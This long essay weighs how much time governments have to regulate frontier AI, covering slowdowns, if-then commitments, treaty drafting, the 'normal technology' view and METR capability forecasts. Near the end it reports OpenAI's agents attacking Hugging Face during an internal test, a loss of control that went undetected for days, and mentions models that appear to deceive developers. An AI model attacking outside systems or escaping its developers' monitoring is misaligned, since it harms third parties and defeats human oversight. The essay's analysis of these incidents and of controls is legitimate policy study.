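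Chinese companies learn from American models, so if American companies held each finished model back for an extra six months, the real gap might stay the same or even widen. But ChinaTalk points out that capabilities would keep growing inside the companies during such delays. The delays would therefore do nothing about the danger of runaway automated research. Limits on computing power or on AI's part in research would address that danger, and ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under them, though probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so losing some computing power slows progress less than one might expect. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*,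 so it would still have about five times as much if it gave up half.

So it seems the United States could slow down briefly without falling behind China, but a long slowdown is harder to defend. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the United States used up that whole lead, it would gain a year at most, and he hopes to gain a year or two. Any more time would have to come from China slowing down as well, either because it had less to copy or because it agreed to.

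A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, uses a mathematical model of a race between two players that suggests what might make a rival state agree to slow down. The model varies the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being tricked, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Amodei's critics worry about the last case. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chip supply is cut. The newspaper observes that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is roughly right, he should give data sharing more attention, though export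 controls could still gain time by widening the gap.

### Who gains from pacing?

The other objection is about motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would drive out new companies and leave the market to existing ones. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. "Cartel" is a harsh word, but antitrust law exists to prevent agreements of this sort, in which the largest companies limit the rate of progress, so Amodei needs a waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, eleven days before the second essay.

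None of this shows that the proposal is wrong, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. His principles cover companies with models at or near the frontier, so they would not apply to a start-up that builds on another company's model. The parts of the plan would also affect companies differently. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader but not a company that is still catching up. The critics have a better case on audits and evaluators, which cost money whatever the size of the firm. A challenger would have to start paying for them just as it became a serious competitor.

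Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is little more than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November, but a similar bill could be a heavy burden for a new company. The evaluator's income also depends on the company it examines. The access may be worth less than the price suggests, because companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect their trade secrets, according to thezvi. In his June essay, Amodei allowed for a government agency to do the testing instead. If the agency chose the evaluators and charged companies according to their size, a small developer would pay less and a large one could not pick its own examiner.

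## The case for building government powers now and using them later

A slowdown in AI development would give slow governments more time. Governments could also do the slow parts of lawmaking early, before they know whether they will need the law. They could hire people who can test models, pass a statute that gives a regulator authority to act, and draft the rules it might impose. On this view, governments could wait until after 2028 to decide what AI companies may build, as long as by the end of that year they are able to make the decision within months and enforce it.

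Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, call this strategy radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term, so innovation would suffer little. The strategy is radical because governments would spend so much on preparing. Winter and Bullock argue that if AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, a government should pay for almost any measure that might help, even one with a 95% chance of being wasted.

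Winter and Bullock's argument has four premises. First, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, it will be so important militarily that it will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives. A preview of the essay lists a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, and the argument works without it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a capable regulator.

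The premise about capacity is a problem for anyone who takes the two-year horizon seriously, because a government that starts building a regulator in January 2027 and needs three years will finish a year too late. With only two years, a lot depends on which parts of the preparation a government can finish first.

### Against the market and against precaution

Some libertarian writers would leave AI to existing laws and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock accept much of their case, agreeing that governments have often regulated new technologies badly and that the barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they think the libertarian position depends on doubting that AI will ever be as powerful as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. If AI does become that powerful, governments will regulate it, and an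 unprepared government is likely to do so hastily and badly.

The comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out that governments built the first ones themselves, and so controlled them before they had passed any laws on them. Private companies are building frontier AI, so a government that waits to establish legal powers has no such control in the meantime.

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and with it any help AI might give in preventing other disasters, such as a pandemic. They also doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the danger much if authoritarian states kept developing AI. They object less to the EU's version of the principle, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

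One objection to writing detailed rules early is that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. The law did little damage, though, so the example gives the objection only weak support. A stronger objection is that regulatory systems are hard to change, so a bad early rule can obstruct a good later one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* raises the same worry about the EU's AI Act, which took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend.

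### What governments would build

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would help a government find out what AI companies have built. Developers would report sensitive matters, such as test results and security arrangements, to a federal agency, and publish the rest so that outsiders could study it. Auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

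A company might leave things out of its reports, so employees need to be able to speak up. California's frontier AI law protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock favour a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect anyone who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The protection would apply even if the developer had broken no law, which matters because so few laws cover AI.

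The government also needs its own testers. Winter and Bullock want Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, permanent by statute and give it more money. Britain's equivalent has about ten times the center's current budget. Because private salaries can be orders of magnitude higher than government ones, Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency.

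Laws on frontier AI have to say which models they cover, and a definition fixed in a statute can go out of date quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such thresholds.

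They also want the government to write detailed security standards for model weights. A company that finds a dangerous ability before release can hold the model back, but this achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen a copy. The standards would be voluntary, although companies might have to meet them to win federal contracts.

Almost none of this lets a government stop a company from doing something. Winter and Bullock say that regulators should have "appropriately flexible authorities", but say little about what those authorities would permit. Of the tools they list, the if-then commitment comes closest to giving governments that power.

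### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment requires safeguards Y to be in place if a model can do X. People who disagree about when X will arrive can still agree to the commitment. Someone who expects X next year also expects the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks X will never arrive expects companies to pay for little more than some tests.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in which a company or regulator chooses a tripwire and decides what a developer must do if a model reaches it. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only if determined users cannot get that advice out of it, and may store the model's weights only where terrorists are highly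 unlikely to steal them. In practice, a developer that could not meet these conditions would probably have to pause development when its models came close to the tripwire.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would give amateurs basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. They can set volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but these trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 therefore gave the model tasks such as answering questions about biology and chemistry, which is much easier than giving real advice. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

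Since the tests are imprecise, a commitment can include a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire. Faster progress shortens the time a buffer provides. A buffer that covers six months of progress at today's pace would last about 18 days if automated research made progress ten times as fast.

By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all adopted voluntary policies along these lines. Anthropic committed to pause when its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade further development of any model that still posed a "critical" level of risk after safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI named its GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach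 its critical level for cyberattacks, and began releasing it two days later with the most powerful cyber tools restricted. The release might have satisfied the 2024 rule, which judged models after safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive its developers. It argues that models have already met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should therefore pause now. People can easily agree to a condition that seems distant, but as it gets closer and pausing would mean a real sacrifice, they have reasons to reinterpret it. A statute would make this harder, because legislators would have to publicly repeal the duty to pause.

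### Agreements drafted before a crisis

States could prepare agreements with each other in the same way. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry currently makes binding international rules on frontier AI nearly impossible. Drawing on past crises, they suggest that an AI disaster could briefly make such rules possible. They recommend drafting agreements beforehand, because diplomats who began drafting only after a disaster might miss the chance.

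The paper's example comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. A US-led amendment to phase down HFCs was fully drafted years before enough countries would support it, so negotiators already had a text when they did, at Kigali in Rwanda in 2016. Informal talks alongside the official ones had also let countries try out positions without committing to them.

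The Kigali Amendment supports only a modest claim. The draft saved time once countries were willing to agree, but they took years to become willing. It also amended a treaty that already had members, regular meetings and ways of dealing with countries that broke the rules. Frontier AI has no such treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on the main obligations, the technical terms and broadly how compliance would work. The rest would come in modules, so that governments could pick those that suited the crisis. Existing organisations would enforce the agreement where possible. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a crash caused by AI, without waiting for a new treaty.

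States could leave difficult questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they approved the agreement. That would make drafting easier, but these questions could also take the longest to settle in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. If a draft left inspections for later, negotiators would have to resolve that dispute during the crisis.

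An international agreement can also contain if-then commitments, under which states accept limits only when a dangerous capability appears. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a LessWrong page about such a treaty, includes the objection that it would let countries "race to the brink" and hope they could stop there. Setting the limits to start well before that point would partly answer this objection. But the earlier the limits apply, the more the treaty resembles the slowdown that rival states have so far refused.

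### A threshold crossed in month 14

Suppose a two-year window opens in month 0, and in month 14 a company's new model crosses the tripwire for biological weapons. One government has testers on staff, a statute that lets a regulator impose safeguards on such models, and a draft rule, while another has none of these. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Months without preparation | Months with preparation |
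|---|---|---|
| The government learns of the capability | 3 | 1 |
| The legislature grants authority | 12 | 0 |
| The regulator hires staff and writes or adapts the rule | 18 | 2 |
| Companies put the safeguards in place | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 6 |
| The rule binds companies in | Month 53 | Month 20 |

The unprepared government takes 24 months to apply its law after passing it, as in the earlier testing law example. Companies also comply faster under the prepared government, because they have known for some time what they would have to do.

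A government with legal authority but no staff or draft would need 27 months and finish in month 41. One with staff and a draft but no authority would need 18 months and finish in month 32. This second government could finish by month 24 only if its legislature passed the statute in four months instead of twelve. Winter and Bullock's measures would provide more staff and information than authority, so whether they would let a government finish within two years depends largely on how fast a frightened legislature can act.

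Even the prepared government leaves the model unregulated for six months. If the company published the weights in month 15, a rule taking effect in month 20 could not recall them. A buffer would help. If tests gave a warning in month 8, the same six-month process would end in month 14, just as the model crossed the tripwire.

### Would governments use the powers?

A government can employ excellent testers and still ignore their findings. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that using a prepared agreement would still depend on political will at the time. They argue that a crisis can create that will for a while, and that preparation lets governments act before it fades.

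But governments also need political will to prepare. Winter and Bullock report that a Senate bill to create a federal testing regime was never treated as having a serious chance of passing. They still consider their measures far more realistic than a moratorium, because the measures cost companies so little. But low cost alone has not been enough. The White House opposed the Utah bill in February, even though that bill would also have cost companies little. A Congress with a different majority may be more receptive.

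An if-then statute would reduce the political will a government needs at the critical moment, because once tests detected the capability, the duty would apply unless somebody acted to stop it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the tests had detected it. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, called deciding when to use the option the harder problem.

### Does it suit the industry?

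Companies benefit when governments ask them for reports now and leave the expensive duties for later. When the Biden administration consulted on its reporting rule, none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have called for more government testing. Their support suggests that they expect the measures to cost them little, though it doesn't make the measures bad.

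Winter and Bullock reply that the small burden is deliberate and that regulators who have studied the reports will write better rules. They do not trust companies to regulate themselves indefinitely. A company has to serve its shareholders, and an industry group cannot force a member to follow its standards when billions of dollars are at stake.

The reply is convincing only if the binding rules eventually come. If a law requires reports but contains no trigger for binding rules, companies can fight those rules later, when they will probably be richer. Including a trigger would bring that fight forward to now, while the rules still seem remote to many of those who would have to obey them.

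### Could a president abuse the powers?

Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. In a real emergency, a president might need to cut an AI company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model. But they think the Trump administration took or threatened such actions against Anthropic to punish it for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also want elected representatives to oversee the regulators, though Bullock admits he cannot promise that nobody would abuse the new powers.

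Wilkinson and colleagues are more willing to create emergency powers in advance. These powers would let a government demand data quickly and temporarily restrict the use of AI systems, but only under conditions defined beforehand and within limits set by courts. This is riskier than Winter and Bullock's list of proposals, but it would supply the legal authority that the list mostly lacks.

A conditional duty in an ordinary statute lies between the two. It tells companies in advance what they will have to do and leaves a president less to decide. It is also more likely to miss the real danger, because legislators have to guess what that will be, much as the British commission on motor cars guessed it would be dust.

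Whoever decides that a model has crossed the tripwire could still abuse that power. Another reader of Bullock's essay pointed out that, after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same were true of the testing agency's leaders, a president could press them to find that a critic's model was dangerous and an ally's was safe. Congress could require a court to confirm the finding before the duty applied, but the hearing would use up some of the months saved by preparing in advance.

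## The case that the two-year deadline is mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments have much longer than two years, because they expect AI to change economies and societies over decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that they are expanding into a book.

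Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it in importance with electricity and the internet, and they accept that models will probably keep improving indefinitely. They doubt, however, that a sudden gain in a model's abilities changes the world equally suddenly. If they are right, governments would still have time to act even if most forecasts of very powerful AI by 2028 came true.

### From a new model to a changed economy

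A new AI method affects many people only after companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work to use those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these steps are slow even when invention is fast. Electric power, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only once they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

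Products can be slow to build too. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar feedback loop, in which better cars collect better data, but they needed more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill people.

On this view, the testing law in the earlier example might not come too late. Suppose a developer finishes a model that can diagnose patients in month 0, another company turns it into a hospital product in month 18, and a tenth of hospitals use the product by month 48. A law that starts to bind companies in month 36 comes three years after the model, but before a tenth of hospitals use the product. Those hospitals can also lose their licences or be sued by patients, so existing law covers much of what they do with the product.

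Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers can do harm without the slow adoption process that institutions such as hospitals go through. Their case on misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders often gain more from a new tool than attackers do. Automated programs have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, but they have become mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that AI might upset this balance for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

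The journalist Derek Thompson, whose article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted that essay, accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He points out that new models can have dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. A reader can consistently accept one argument and reject the other, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves.

So governments may have years to write rules for AI in medicine or hiring, but much less time to prepare for cyberattacks. The 2025 essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, so it does little to address the worry that a rival could gain a decisive military lead.

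### Why an early law can be worse than a late one

The law professor Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, argue that legislators are more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), they call statutes "sticky". Companies reorganise around a law once it passes, and some people come to depend on it for their living, so even a bad law tends to stay in force.

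One of their examples is a fixed computing threshold, which covers more models as developers use more computing power. Another is a California rule on the flammability of furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. They also warn that if an agency has no experts to read the reports a law requires, the law produces only the appearance of oversight.

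Dickinson and Frazier would rely first on the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames someone or an autonomous machine injures them, a court can ask whether the product was defective or the company careless, as it would with an older technology. If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier would want it to expire unless renewed, to take effect only when the government can enforce it, and to require a later review of whether it worked.

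An expiry date is a good way to deal with laws that are hard to repeal. A frontier AI law passed in 2027 could lapse in 2030 unless Congress found it useful enough to renew. But delaying a law until an agency is competent could delay it forever if Congress never funds the agency. Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that legislators will adopt these measures, because voters reward visible action.

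A more serious drawback of relying on the courts is that they usually award damages after somebody has been hurt, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Dickinson and Frazier allow for "targeted, temporary statutes" where new, systemic risks emerge. Many people who worry about 2028 would say that frontier AI already poses such a risk.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a related argument in *History's message about regulating AI*, which he wrote for Brookings some years before the current generation of models. He thinks governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. With railways, he says, they regulated matters such as rates and worker safety, and left the tracks and switches alone. The distinction is harder to draw than he suggests. In 1893 Congress protected American railway workers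 by regulating the equipment, requiring automatic couplers and air brakes.

Wheeler also recognised that his approach is harder when a technology spreads quickly. The spindle, a typical machine of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave governments time to adjust, and he expected AI to spread faster. His advice was "Don't panic and don't stand still". The title of his 2026 article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, suggests that he does not want governments to wait.

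### Is the law really behind?

The New York Times ran the headline "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind" in September 2026 (quoted in Parekh (2026), *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*). The social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls this kind of story the "law-lag narrative". Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that this narrative misdescribes technologies that governments planned and paid for.

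Doezema and Frahm point out that governments had been publishing strategies to promote AI since at least 2017. Britain gave tax breaks to AI companies, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven research institutes. Even the original draft of the EU's AI Act had the stated aim of giving people the confidence to use AI and encouraging businesses to develop it. On this account, governments noticed AI and chose to speed it up, and talking about the need to catch up with it lets them avoid defending that choice.

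This usefully corrects the pacing problem by suggesting that governments can affect the pace through what they fund as well as what they forbid. But it fits nuclear weapons better than frontier AI, whose funding now comes mostly from private investors. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about 580 times as much as the foundation announced for its seven institutes. A government that stopped funding AI research today would probably not slow the leading companies much. And even if governments helped create the present situation, they could still run out of time to deal with it.

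### What they would do before 2029

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help hospitals, schools and power grids to test their defences with AI, and encourage security experts to report the flaws they find. They would also improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which a bioterrorist might need. These measures would be useful even against attackers without AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, treats resilience as part of competing with other countries, so a government that worries about China need not see it as a distraction.

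The 2025 essay also prioritises better evidence, recommending early warning systems, reports of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and research on how criminals actually use AI. Winter and Bullock want much of this too, but they disagree more with Narayanan and Kapoor about what should follow. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on publishing their weights, because they think such rules would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society exposed if one model leaked.

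They do not reject every control on models. In their 2026 essay, they call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. Voluntary tests before release rank low. Sanders's proposed suspension of advanced AI development would rank high on the first two counts, though it would go through Congress.

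Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences would gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. By the same estimate, a hospital has only months to prepare before openly available models can do what the best closed ones already can. So although Narayanan and Kapoor reject a two-year deadline for controlling AI models, their estimate implies a shorter one for strengthening society's defences. They admit that the US government is bad at this work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming.

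Enforcing existing law would be faster than passing new laws, because existing law already binds AI companies. In *Slippery slop* (2026), Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the rules on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices cover much of what these companies do. She notes that several judges have already let lawsuits based on such rules go forward. But she does not think existing law is enough, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems.

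The attack on Hugging Face is an early test of existing law. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November the Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" gives the company a defence, because it draws attention away from how managers designed the tests. The investigations show that officials can begin to act without a new AI statute. Whether companies change how they test their models probably depends on what penalties follow.

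### The argument after 2026

Rapid progress does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They said in advance that a breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about it, which makes it hard to test on capabilities alone. But they named the rate of adoption as a figure to watch, and they made a few predictions that the year's evidence bears on.

The economic side of their argument has held up fairly well. When Thompson wrote in May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below five per cent, and some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI were growing. But businesses are adopting AI agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, though most had not yet reached that stage. One reason may be that agents' reliability lags behind their accuracy.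 The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes to measure this gap.

The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This does not quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, a point the 2025 essay had already made about an earlier test. But it counts against the broader idea that trained humans are close to the limit of persuasion.

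The incidents with AI agents were a bigger problem for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The 2025 essay imagined a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wants them quickly, and predicted that the robot's makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The theory could still hold if an agent that can reach the internet counts as deployed even during an internal test, but a law on deployment would then have to cover experiments inside AI companies, which governments know little about.

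The incidents also cast doubt on the claim that AI is a tool people can keep under control. A former OpenAI safety researcher wrote in *The fix isn't hard* (DT Next, 2026) that AI is not sentient but is not "simply a tool of its wielder" either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times' summit in November that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets.

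Kapoor and Narayanan replied in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They place themselves between the cybersecurity experts and the AI safety researchers, many of whom see the attacks as a crisis for alignment. They have argued since 2025 that developers should rely mainly on controls outside the model, such as limiting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does. The July attack supports their view that such controls matter. But their 2025 guide to the theory, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also said that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard, and OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, failed to do it. OpenAI may simply have been careless, in which case ordinary security work could fix the problem.

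Automated AI research is the development most likely to prove Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrong. In 2025 they wrote that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory. Narayanan was more cautious in a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* He said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he still expected AI's effects to take decades.

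His exception covers the event that many of the two-year warnings are about. The authors have some evidence that it is not close. An August essay, listed in their newsletter's index, *At a glance*, argues that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In the study behind it, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and results from the summer of 2026 don't show what agents will be able to do in 2028.

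The 2025 guide says that if the theory is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. If AI research then became automated, a government that had followed the theory would have stronger hospitals and better information, but no power to stop a training run. Narayanan and Kapoor do advise governments to become readier to change course, but doing so within months would require some of the legal authority that Winter and Bullock's proposals also mostly lack.

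## How much time the forecasts allow

Much of the belief in a short deadline goes back to a chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives each model tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve of its success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

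In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Horizons doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. The recent period is more relevant to what companies do now, but it contains few models, so one strong model can shift the estimate.

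The highest estimates on the chart are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the test was too easy to measure its ability precisely. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

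METR published new measurements on 20 November, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Growth stayed exponential on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

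*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a further doubt about the scale itself. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the later progress look more impressive, because models needed about 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40 but only about 11 months to get from 40 minutes to more than 5 hours.

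### Twenty-four months of doubling

A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would grow roughly 300-fold.

Suppose the best models now have a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models in two years would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about six months. If it doubles every seven months, those tasks would take a person about a month. During each extra year that a legislature spends on a bill, the horizon would grow eightfold on the first trend and a little over threefold on the second. The testing law in the earlier example began to bind companies 24 months after it passed, so on the faster trend the models it first covered would have had a horizon 64 times as long as that of the models available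 when it passed.

A model with a horizon 64 times longer isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. A model could have a long horizon in programming and still be no help to someone trying to grow a virus. It could also do great harm through short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up, but an attacker can divide up the search for software flaws in the same way. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in 2026, in every major operating system and web browser.

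A company that wants to remove people from its research also needs far more reliable agents than an attacker does. An attacker who fails half the time can often try again, but if the company's agents failed that often, somebody would have to check everything they do.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Many of those who warn about 2028 are more concerned with whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unpublished test scores, data on training and about 15 staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

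Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which is part of the evidence that AI progress is accelerating, rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for around 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

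Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it withheld information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgment about what they most need to know.

Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. Mythos had a much larger training run than its predecessors, and large runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the public part of METR's evidence. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier models, so it may have been partly catching up.

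The difference between 1.4 and 2 is larger than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
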